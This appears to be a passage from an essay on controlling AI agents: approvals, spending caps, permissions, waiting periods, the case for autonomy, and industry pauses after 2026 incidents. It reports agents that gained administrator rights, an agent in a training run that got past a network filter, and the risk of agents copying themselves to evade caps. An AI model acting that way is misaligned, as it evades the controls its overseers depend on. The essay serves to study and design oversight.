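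An organisation can limit what its agents do without relying on anyone to react quickly, for example by requiring approval only for irreversible acts. If these make up one call in 100, the 50 agents send ten requests an hour instead of 100, and a single reviewer can spend up to six minutes on each. Work still stops whenever an agent needs approval and nobody is available. People must also decide correctly which acts are irreversible, and CrowdStrike's update showed how easily they can get this wrong. Nobody can undo the copying of secret data, for example, but it looks harmless because it leaves the original file unchanged. The rule also misses harm that builds up through many small steps, each of them reversible.

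Caps on rate and number can contain that kind of harm. If each agent may spend at most €1,000 an hour, there are 50 agents and people need six hours to respond, the loss cannot exceed €300,000. A cap on each agent achieves little without a cap on their number, because an agent that can start copies of itself can spend without limit. Caps also make losses that would have doubled every hour grow by a fixed amount instead, so a slow response does much less damage. But the company can no longer handle a sudden rush of legitimate orders, and managers who raise the cap for a busy season may forget to lower it again. A cap cannot stop a single disastrous act, such as publishing a customer database, or a theft that stays below the limit for months.

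Narrow permissions limit the kinds of action an agent can take, rather than the number. For example, a company can let an agent read invoices and prepare payments but not change a supplier's bank details. This protection works at any hour and however fast the agent acts, but the agent could still pay a forged invoice. Reid and colleagues point out that tight restrictions also confine agents to procedural tasks, which rules out much of what makes a general-purpose agent useful. Staff have to keep the permissions up to date, and they may grant broad access to avoid the trouble. Permissions also don't help if the software that enforces them has a flaw, as when OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights in June.

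An enforced waiting period delays the effect of an agent's decision. A company might hold payments to new recipients for 24 hours and keep deleted files for 30 days. This gives people time to respond even if the agent acted within a second. It also delays legitimate payments to new recipients, and customers will ask for exceptions. Waiting periods are unsuitable for urgent defensive actions, which an organisation can instead authorise in advance.

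The wait helps only if someone checks the queue before it ends. A payment requested on Friday evening with a 24-hour wait would go out on Saturday evening, before anyone returned to the office. The company could count only working hours, or cancel any payment that nobody has reviewed. Cancelling is safer, but it could leave wages or the electricity bill unpaid.

Some of these limits reduce harm that others allow. Narrow permissions still let an agent pay a forged invoice, but a spending cap limits the loss and a waiting period gives staff a chance to cancel the payment. All of these limits fail if the agent can change their settings, so the organisation has to prevent it from doing so.

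### The case for wider autonomy

Approvals slow agents down, in addition to requiring reviewers' wages. Suppose that an agent in the earlier example waits ten minutes for each approval and does nothing in the meantime. Each hour of work produces two requests, so the agent waits 20 minutes for every hour it works, which reduces its output by a quarter. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes fixed checkpoints for predefined actions, with further requests when an agent is uncertain or when costs or unusual behaviour accumulate. The fixed checkpoints are still necessary because an agent that asks for help only when it is uncertain will not ask when it is confidently wrong.

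People who favour autonomy can also point out that human control isn't always safer. In the Tempe crash, the software suppressed hard braking partly to give the operator time to take control, but she wasn't watching the road. The crew of the USS Vincennes had accurate data and still shot down an airliner. If an agent makes fewer mistakes than the person checking it, and that person sometimes rejects correct actions, the check can make the work slower and less accurate.

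A more optimistic argument is that the problem is temporary, because people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines, or because better-behaved models will need less supervision. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* considers both views and replies that a search engine only offers results for a person to judge, while an agent acts. That is a good reason for caution with consequential actions, but much of what agents do is closer to search, and a company gains almost nothing by requiring approval before an agent reads a public web page.

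Reid and colleagues raise the possibility of treating an agent like an apprentice and giving it more freedom as it builds up a record. How much freedom a record justifies depends on its length. If reviewers have checked 1,000 actions carefully and found no dangerous one, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the 50 agents, which make 1,000 calls an hour, would make about three dangerous calls an hour. The company would have good grounds to stop requiring approval for reversible actions, but much weaker grounds to let the agents delete its backups. The record also loses much of its value when the company installs a new model or gives the agents a different task. Unlike an apprentice, an agent cannot be held responsible for its mistakes, so somebody at the company has to take responsibility for them.

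### Pausing AI development

Institutions take much longer to respond than reviewers do. The EU proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its oversight duties for high-risk systems will not begin until December 2027, more than six and a half years later. AI companies can change course faster, as OpenAI and Anthropic did after the incidents of July 2026.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The Press Trust of India reported a second, broader pause at OpenAI in September, after an agent in a training run got past a network filter. The pause covered all other training, testing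 and use of OpenAI's most capable models with tools.

The August pause has ended, but the September pause had no set end date. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. OpenAI alone decides when it is confident enough, so outsiders can't use that condition to tell when the pause should end.

Rosenbacke and colleagues describe the wider calls for a slower pace. In September Dario Amodei wrote that the industry must improve the most advanced models more slowly, and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access similar to that of employees. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed and made the same commitment. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but said the details still needed work. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests methods for making AI systems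 safe, estimated the risk of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. This is a personal judgement, but he works on the problem and has no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate the risk.

A company that pauses alone may fall behind without making anyone safer, since its competitors can continue. Amodei accepts that the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down, and he thinks more ambitious global agreements are unlikely. Investors add to the pressure. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026. A company with commitments that large needs the revenue from new models.

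Others in the industry reject a slowdown and say that companies should get the engineering right, with independent evaluators questioning them as financial auditors do. This argument is strong when the fault is known. For example, OpenAI could have closed its agents' route to the internet in May without slowing model development. A slowdown would also delay models that help defenders find and repair software flaws. But better engineering does not help with faults that nobody has found yet, and finding them takes time.

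Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want companies to publish how long they take to build a system and how long they take to check it. If a company finishes a new model every three months and has one team that needs four months to check each, after two years it will have built eight models and checked five. A second team would stop the backlog from growing, which supports those who would rather hire more checkers than slow down. But each model would still need four months of checking, so the company would have to hold it back for that long or use it unchecked.

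Rosenbacke and colleagues regard publishing these numbers as a step that one company can take without waiting for the others. They do not ask any company to slow down. Publication would not stop anything by itself, and they want it followed by contracts and laws that give outsiders the power to stop a system. They also want companies to show that their own stop mechanism has worked, either in real use or in a test with independent observers. A company could choose one model, shut down every running copy and measure how long that takes. The test would interrupt research and perhaps service to customers, but it would show whether the company could do in an hour what took OpenAI ten days in July.
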